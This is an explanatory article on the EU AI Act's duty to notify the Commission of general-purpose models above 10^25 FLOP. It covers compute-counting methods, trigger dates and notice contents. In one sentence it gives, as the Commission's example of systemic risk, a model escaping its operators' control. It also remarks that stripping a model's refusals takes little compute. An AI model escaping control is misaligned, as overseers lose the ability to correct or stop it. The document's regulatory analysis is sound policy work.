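# The EU AI Act's duty to notify the Commission of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

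## What the duty requires and whom it binds

Article 52 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires the developer of an especially powerful AI model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer must do so within two weeks after the model crosses a threshold set in the Act or the developer learns that it will. The article is part of Chapter V, which covers the large models on which companies build products such as chatbots and tools that sort job applications. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning the finished products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

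In practice, the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training computation, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Only "a handful of companies" were developing such models at the time.

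A model that crosses the threshold falls into a class the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). Besides notifying the Commission, developers of these models must also meet the duties in Article 55, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission ordinarily learns who has these duties from the notification.

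### The terms

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. This definition is loose, and Section 2.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) adds a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or only forecasts weather does not count, even at 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, the provider of a weather-only model above 10^25 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, whereas the provider of a large language model of that size almost certainly would. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU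 can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a risk tied to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread at scale. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a model that escapes its operators' control. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models (Article 3(64)), so the standard rises as those models improve.

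The duty applies only to the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge (Article 3(3)). It applies wherever the provider is based, but a company outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model there. An employer that buys its staff licences for an existing model is not a provider, according to the FAQ of the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service for companies. A company that retrains someone else's model can become one. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The duty also applies to open-source developers, because the Act exempts them from some paperwork for ordinary models but from none for systemic-risk models.

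Placing on the market means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity (Article 3(9) and (10)). This includes offering the model for download or through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model. The Act separately defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use to a customer or for the supplier's own use. That term applies to systems, not to models on their own, and much of the later argument about internal use depends on this difference.

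The recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) refer to notifying the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, while Article 52 refers to notifying the Commission. Both mean the Commission, because under Article 3(47), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

### Two routes into the class

A model can qualify as a systemic-risk model in two ways under Article 51(1), according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under point (a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission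 can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to meet point (a), if the cumulative computation used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. That total includes more than the main training run. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but until it succeeds, the model stays in the class, and no Commission decision is needed to put it there.

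Article 52(1) applies the duty to notify to models that meet the condition in point (a). According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may itself designate the model as one.

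The Commission treats the compute thresholds as the only triggers for notification until it adopts further legislation on benchmarks, according to a footnote to Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines. The Service Desk likewise tells providers below 10^25 FLOP that it does not expect a notification from them unless the Commission has designated their model. The literal text is broader, because the condition in point (a) is having high-impact capabilities, and 10^25 FLOP is only one way of showing them. A developer that matched the best models in the world with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore seem to owe a notice. The Commission's reading makes the duty much easier to apply, because a company can count its compute but would struggle to prove how its model compares with every rival. It also means that the Commission has to find unusually efficient frontier models by means other than notification.

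### Why the notice comes before the model is finished

The Act asks for notice sooner than two weeks after training ends, and Recital 112 explains why. Training a large model takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 112*. A company reserves the chips and budgets the run in advance, so it can work out before training ends whether the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines go further and ask providers to estimate the total before the main run starts.

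The recital also gives the purpose of early notice, which is to let the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models are coming to market and to let providers start talking to the Office sooner. Timing matters most for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, the provider may find it harder to take the measures that the Act requires.

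The Commission said in March 2025 that some duties apply during the development of models intended for the market, and it gave notification as an example. This appears to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, as a model halfway through training has not. But the Commission must be right about models intended for the market, since otherwise the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no effect.

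It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model that its developer plans to use only internally. The duty falls on a provider, and a company becomes one by placing a model on the market, so such a developer can argue that it owes no notice. But the Commission treats at least some internal use as placing on the market, and a company that is still training a model may not have decided whether to release it.

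### A notice is not an application

Articles 51 and 52 do not require a provider to get permission before training or releasing a model. Article 52 also sets no waiting period after notification and no deadline for the Commission to reply. A provider could therefore notify the Commission one day and release the model the next without breaching Article 52, though it would have to be meeting its other duties by then.

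The Act requires a provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, according to the Service Desk. Chapter V requires no such check for models. The Commission comes closest to ruling on a model when a provider argues in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument, but the provider's duties continue while it decides, and nothing in the article delays the model's release.

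The Commission instead has powers over models already on the market, including the power to order a provider to withdraw one. The guidelines describe the intended relationship as collaborative, with "close informal cooperation" during training. A provider that expects to deal with the AI Office for years has reasons to listen to it before launch, but the Office's influence at that stage depends on the provider's willingness to talk.

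### The three dates

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the duty to notify, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Section 5.3 of the guidelines, providers had two weeks from that day to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models that were already trained, in training or planned, and that would be released later. The first deadline was therefore 16 August 2025.

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The guidelines state that the duties still applied during that year, so a company that failed to notify was in breach but faced no fine in that period. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) wrongly reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply with the legislation, though this fairly described their incentives.

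Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's request for notices in August 2025 covered only models due to enter the market after the start of that month, so a provider whose model was already on the market could apparently wait.

The Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which builds a model's general abilities) as a single model, whatever names the provider sells them under. The Service Desk concludes that a "release" happening now may still fall under this grace period, and that telling whether it does may require technical details that are not public.

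The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 law amending the Act, appears to have changed none of this. The Commission's online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 carry no such marks. Their key phrases also match those that the guidelines quoted a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which relays a Commission statement, describes delays only for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. It confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models starts on 2 August 2026 and mentions no change to the 2027 date.

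### What is publicly known about notifications

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no official information on how many notifications the Commission has received or who sent them.

Article 52(6) should eventually fill part of the gap. It requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline for the first list, and no official list seems to be public yet. The Commission's own page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. A list also would not settle how well the duty works, because it would mix models that providers notified with models that the Commission designated, unless the Commission separated them.

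The notifications are unlikely to become public. Providers file them through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission runs to keep such documents confidential. In an April 2026 copy of its FAQ, the Service Desk describes notification as one of the "straightforward" duties and expects providers to send their notices "without any further delay". The wording reads like a reminder to companies that were late, though the Commission does not call it one, and it may date from the previous summer.

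The list of signatories to the Code of Practice, the voluntary code by which providers can show that they comply with the Act, cannot stand in for the missing names. A company may sign without having a systemic-risk model, and a company that has one must notify the Commission even if it refuses to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that Meta has not signed.

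The AI Office first used the new powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests, although Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The reported subjects did not include late or missing notifications.

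## Counting training compute against the 10^25 threshold

Providers calculate their own training compute. The Act sets a threshold but no method of counting, so the European Commission added an annex to its July 2025 guidelines that explains what to count and describes two common methods. One estimates compute from the chips used, and the other from the size of the model and its training data. Annex A.2 also allows any other method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

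### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips reach. Chips often wait for data from memory and from each other, so U is usually well below 100%.

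Suppose a company trains a model on 16,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second, the figure that the Commission uses for the H100, a common training chip. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so:

C = 16,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

These chips perform about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the run crosses the threshold after about 18 days, less than a third of the way through. The company could have calculated this before starting the run.

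When a provider adds chips partway through a training run, the Commission lets it split the run into periods with a constant number of chips and add up the compute for each period. If a run uses different types of chips, such as old and new ones, H is the average of their peak performance, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

U is the number most likely to be wrong. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip was busy, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while delivering 40% of its peak. Using 95% in the formula instead of 40% would raise the estimate from 3.3 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25. A subtler error comes from counting repeated work. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results (activations) and computes them again later. The Commission does not count this recomputation, so a provider should also leave it out of U.

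All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish training sooner, but the switch does not lower its count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that the Act refer to "operations" instead of "floating-point operations". The current wording could matter if developers ever trained large models mainly with whole-number arithmetic, which on a literal reading would not count at all.

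### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method does not need any information about the chips. For a standard large language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

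For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. On the 16,000 chips above, the whole run would take about 66 days.

D includes repeated passes over the same data. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

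The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters on each token. If our 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion of them per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Providers of such models have to use the Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each full pass.

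The shortcut also ignores the cost of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text that the model takes in at once (its context). According to a footnote in Annex A.2, this cost is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. That test is too easy to be useful, since a model with a few hundred thousand parameters would pass it even with a context of a million tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the context length with the model's width, a far smaller number than the parameter count. 6 × P × D is therefore likely to underestimate the compute used to train a model heavily on very long documents.

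Providers can combine the two methods, for example by using the formula for the main run, where they know the exact number of tokens, and chip logs for the later stages.

### What goes into the total

Deciding which computation to include is harder than doing the arithmetic. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes compute used for anything a developer does to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. In Annex A.1, the Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

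The following count:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters
- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well
- the generation of synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the provider throws away
- the training of any other model whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point

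The following do not:

- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- failed experiments, and exploratory research that helps only through what the staff learn from it
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one
- the training of reward models and value functions, helper models that score the main model's work during reinforcement learning
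- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the repeated computation of activations to save memory

The Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

A company counts the compute used to generate a batch of data if any of that batch ends up in the model. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the company discards all the results, it counts none of that compute.

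Annex A.1 does not mention reinforcement learning by name. The parameter updates clearly count, but much of the compute goes into the model's attempts at the tasks before each update. These attempts are in effect private, machine-made training data, so the provider should probably also count the compute used to generate them, including the ones it discards. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the reward model counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but does not mention the compute used to run it, which arguably contributes to the main model's capabilities.

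Distillation has a similar split. A company that spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and distils it into a small one does not add the 10^26 to the small model's total. If the large model writes private training data for the small one, however, the compute for writing it does count. (Whether the company must notify the large model, if it never releases it, is a separate question.)

It is also unclear when to stop counting. Recital 111 covers activities "prior to deployment", while the Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it. Under the Commission's approach, the model has crossed the threshold, but the company could cite the recital to argue that it has not.

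Annex A.1 also leaves unclear how to count compute for models built from the same pre-training run. Suppose a company makes two products from a pre-training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning each. Each product has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission treats them as one model, and together they have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The general rule favours the lower figure, since fine-tuning one product did not add to the other's capabilities.

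### A borderline case

These rules can decide whether a provider owes a notification at all. Take a company with the following plan:

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Non-public synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

If the company counted only its main training run, its total would be 20% below the threshold. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to exactly 10^25, but Article 51(2) requires more than that, so the company crosses the threshold only when it also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

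Generating synthetic data could plausibly take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters would use that much to write 1.5 trillion tokens.

I doubt that the company could lower its total by publishing the synthetic data. On a literal reading of the exclusion, this would remove 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total back to exactly 10^25. But the Commission's reason for the exclusion is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to excuse a company that collects such data from the web, but the company that generated the data knows it is synthetic.

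### What the 30% margin does

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must also document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

If an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so it could exceed the threshold. The whole range falls below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24, and above it only if the estimate is over about 1.4 × 10^25.

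The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the compute that the provider actually used. The margin only allows for some imprecision in estimating that compute, so it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Under Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, a provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify because of that estimate alone, but it must watch its compute closely and notify if it learns that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. A provider this close to the threshold should refine its estimate or talk to the AI Office, because one more round of fine-tuning could take the model over.

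The margin gives providers some leeway. If a provider estimates 1.1 × 10^25 from chip logs and 9 × 10^24 from the formula, each figure is within 30% of the other. The provider is supposed to report the one it believes, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it had chosen the lower figure to avoid notifying.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

When a company retrains another company's model, the Commission assesses under Section 3.2 of the guidelines whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses a third of the original training compute as a rough indicator of such a change.

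For a dense model, this means training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or 5 trillion more tokens for the 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training the same model on a billion tokens would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that become providers in this way as exceptional.

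If the original model is a systemic-risk model and the modification passes the one-third test, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the other duties for systemic-risk models.

Often the modifier will not know how much compute the original model took. If it also cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 when it is not. This substitute can be much stricter than the usual limit of a third of the original's training compute. The research group Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. If that model's compute were unknown and could not be estimated, a modifier would reach the substitute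 limit with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the usual one.

A modifier can also cross the 10^25 threshold when the original model was below it. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with another 5 × 10^24. The added compute is more than one-third of the original, so it passes the one-third test. Annex A.1 also counts the compute behind any weights used as a starting point, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The company would therefore seem to have a duty to notify the Commission, even though its own training used only half the threshold amount.

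The one-third rule is weak because a small amount of training can change a model's risks a great deal. For example, removing a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat a company that does this as a provider, because its underlying test includes changes in systemic risk and it promises to assess cases individually. But a company relying on the published indicator would not expect this.

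### How many models are above the threshold

In July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, only one model available in the EU, Inflection's Inflection-2, had an officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put a few others above the threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above the threshold at about 30.

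The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number today must be higher.

Most of these figures are educated guesses. Epoch calls only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, a far larger error than the 30% that the Commission allows providers. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that a model estimated at 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold, but not that one estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 does.

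The list also does not show how many notifications the Commission should have received. Some of the models may never have reached the EU market, and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch leaves out fine-tuned variants but lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 separately. The Commission would count those two as one model if they came from the same pre-training run.

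*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates by extrapolation that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It too cautions that this is not a forecast of how many models the Act will cover. If the threshold does not change, the AI Office will probably still have to supervise several times as many models as it would have in 2025.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

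The Act is ultimately concerned with what models can do, and the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for that. The Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Epoch AI also considers compute a useful proxy, since models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

I think the best argument for measuring compute is that a company knows the figure in advance, which is also the reasoning behind early notification. Nobody can benchmark a model that does not exist yet, and forecasts of benchmark scores are less reliable than a chip budget.

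The main argument against using compute as the measure is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the models in Epoch's test, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. But its benchmark scores were like those of a model above the threshold, and Epoch's method estimated its training compute from them at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

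Distillation widens the gap between training compute and ability, since a small model can inherit abilities from a large one without inheriting its compute total. Reasoning models also widen it because they use extra computation when answering a question. That computation does not count towards training, so Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of such models from their scores.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most capable. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model with the same training compute and similar abilities would be well behind the frontier today, but its provider would still have to notify the Commission and then, to avoid the systemic-risk classification, argue against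 it.

A different objection is that the Commission starts from the provider's own compute figure. It can demand information, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the other compute-based regimes the paper examines have an independent technical way to verify that a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its training runs.

I think these objections show that compute is a poor measure of risk but a reasonable first filter. The Commission can correct the filter's errors by exempting a model that the threshold catches by mistake or designating a dangerous one that it misses. But both kinds of error become more common every year that the threshold stays the same.

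### Whether the threshold has changed

As of early October 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted or proposed a change. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it through a delegated act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block. The Commission could change the number or add further thresholds, as it suggested in March 2025. According to its FAQ, the Commission "must adjust" the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, but the Act does not set a timetable or a formula.

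In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The Digital Omnibus does not appear to have changed it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. In April 2025, this would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to 2, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. But the same paper's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, more than twice as many as exceeded 10^25 in April 2025.

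With a higher threshold, some leading models would also not have triggered a notification when they were new. Epoch estimates that training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the threshold makes more sense if the Commission adds a test based on capabilities at the same time.

The Commission could also change which models meet the threshold, without changing the number itself, by revising the counting rules in its guidelines. For example, counting the compute used to train a distilled model's parent would bring in many smaller models. The Commission does not seem to have revised the rules. In April 2026, the Danish version of its download page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), still offered the guidelines of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them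 18 July 2026, which is probably an error for 2025, though it could refer to a revision. A provider close to the threshold should check that it has the current annex before relying on these rules.

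## When the two weeks begin and what the notification contains

Under Article 52(1), the two weeks start when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or when "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice the condition is usually the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, so the first trigger is the day the running total passes that figure. The second trigger comes earlier, and how much earlier depends on what counts as knowing that the model will meet the condition.

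Two weeks is the maximum. The provider must notify "without delay", according to the European Commission's current text of the article, so a company that has its figures ready on the first day has no good reason to wait.

The drafting is awkward. The opening words, "Where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", would on their own mean that no notice is due until the model meets the condition. But the sentence then adds a trigger that applies earlier, when it becomes known that the model will meet it. The article also leaves open who has to know, and an engineer may know weeks before the board does.

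### How the Commission reads the second trigger

Section 2.3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines replaces the test of whether a provider knows its model will cross the threshold with whether it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to do so. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

The Commission therefore wants providers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider keeps tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notifies the Commission if it finds that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Providers can do small experimental runs before making the estimate, because the Commission considers a model's life to begin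 with the large run.

On this reading, a company cannot postpone its deadline by declining to calculate its training compute, and what particular people in the company knew matters less. The law firm Steptoe reads the guidelines the same way and advises providers to estimate compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

The test is looser than the Act's wording, though. "Will be met" suggests near certainty, so a provider that saw a 60% chance of crossing the threshold could argue that it did not yet know it would cross. That argument might succeed in court, since the guidelines are not binding. But hardly anything about an unfinished training run is certain, because hardware can fail and budgets can shrink. If only certainty counted, the second trigger would almost never come before the first and would serve little purpose.

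The same approach applies to a company that retrains someone else's systemic-risk model. If it plans to use more than a third of the original training compute, it should notify when it can foresee this, without waiting until it has used that much.

### A worked calendar

Take the 16,000-chip run from the previous section, which uses about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP over two months. Suppose that this figure includes all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that the company intends from the outset to release the model in the EU. Its calendar looks like this:

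- 1 March: management approves the compute
- 1 April: training starts
- 19 April: the running total passes 10^25 FLOP
- 31 May: training ends
- June: the company's own staff start using the model
- 1 September: the company releases the model in the EU

The deadline depends on which event starts the two weeks:

| Starting event | Last day to notify | Time before or after EU release |
|---|---|---|
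| Approval of the compute, 1 March | 15 March | 170 days before |
| An estimate made on the eve of training, 31 March | 14 April | 140 days before |
| Crossing of the threshold, 19 April | 3 May | 121 days before |
| End of training, 31 May | 14 June | 79 days before |
| EU release, 1 September | 15 September | 14 days after |

Nothing in Article 52 supports the last two rows. The plausible dates are 15 March, before training starts, and 3 May, when the run has already used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half its total.

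The text supports 15 March, since the better reading is that the two weeks run from whichever event comes first. A company that preferred 3 May could argue that the word "or" lets it count from either event. But then no company would ever have to act on the earlier one, which is hard to reconcile with "without delay".

Recital 112 supports the same reading, but less decisively than it first appears. In the wording Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers "are able to know" that a model will meet the threshold "before the training is completed". That phrase does not rule out a notice on 3 May, which would also arrive before training was complete. The recital's reasoning is more helpful. Providers can know early because they allocate compute upfront, which the company in this calendar did on 1 March.

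The exact day the two weeks begin is open to some argument. The Commission wants an estimate before the run starts but does not set a date for it, so a company that made its first proper estimate on 31 March could claim to have until 14 April. That claim would be weak for this run, because the planned total is more than three times the threshold. The company would have to cut the run by about 70% to stay below the threshold, so anyone who approved the budget could tell that the run would cross it.

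The claim would be stronger if management had approved something vaguer on 1 March, such as a block of chips for research, without deciding how much would go to any one model. The two weeks would then start when the company settled on a run large enough to cross the threshold. A planned total of 1.1 × 10^25 would also leave doubt about whether the run would cross it, because an estimate accurate to within 30% could be too high. But the Commission asks providers to notify if their estimate is above the threshold, with no exception for narrow margins.

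Under Section 2.3.1 of the guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk class when it meets the condition, not when the provider notifies the Commission. In this example, the model meets the condition on 19 April, so the Commission would know about it from 15 March, about five weeks before the extra duties apply.

### The deadline of August 2025

Both triggers might already have occurred for unreleased models that providers had trained or planned before the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission therefore counted the two weeks from that day, making the deadline 16 August.

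The inclusion of planned models is good evidence that the Commission understands the second trigger to cover training runs that have not begun.

If the dates above had been in 2025, the company would have had until 16 August to notify the Commission, 16 days before release. If it had instead released the model on 1 July 2025, before the duty applied, it would have had until August 2027.

The Commission also invited providers that expected trouble complying to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. Neither offer changed the two-week deadline for notices. A company could ask for more time on its risk assessments, for example, but it could still report its compute estimate on time.

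The final date is unclear for models already on the market before August 2025. Article 111(3) requires their providers to take the necessary steps to comply "by 2 August 2027". The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, which might suggest that the two weeks only start then and end on 16 August. Because the FAQ only summarises the law, a careful provider would send its notice by 2 August.

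### What goes into the notice

The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". In Section 2.3.2, the Commission interprets this as covering two things in particular:

- the provider's compute estimate, in FLOP and to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

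For the run above, the core of the notice could fit in a short paragraph. The company would report 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it had multiplied 16,000 chips by 60 days, a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second and 40% utilisation. If the 40% was an assumption taken from an earlier run, the company would say so. A company that had retrained another provider's model would report the compute it used or planned to use for the retraining, because that amount triggered its own duty.

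The estimate's second significant figure is more precise than the counting rules require. With a 30% margin, a reported 3.3 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^25. Rounding would also reduce an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold, so a provider with such an estimate should include the unrounded number in its description of the method.

An early notice also cannot provide quite what the Act requires. On 15 March the model does not exist, so the company cannot demonstrate that the model "has" met the requirement. It can only show its plan and the arithmetic behind it. The Commission evidently accepts this, since it refers throughout to compute that a provider has used or expects to use.

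The Commission's list does not include the model's capabilities, benchmark scores or safety test results, much of which a company could not supply before training. A company often knows at that stage what it wants the model for, but the list also omits intended uses, whether by customers or by the company's own staff, and the planned release date. In the calendar above, the AI Office could receive a complete notice in March and learn nothing from it about the internal use that begins in June.

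A provider that disputes the classification must send much more, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The words "in particular" leave the list open, so the Commission could also ask for more in ordinary cases, but a provider that sent only the two listed items would still have followed the guidelines.

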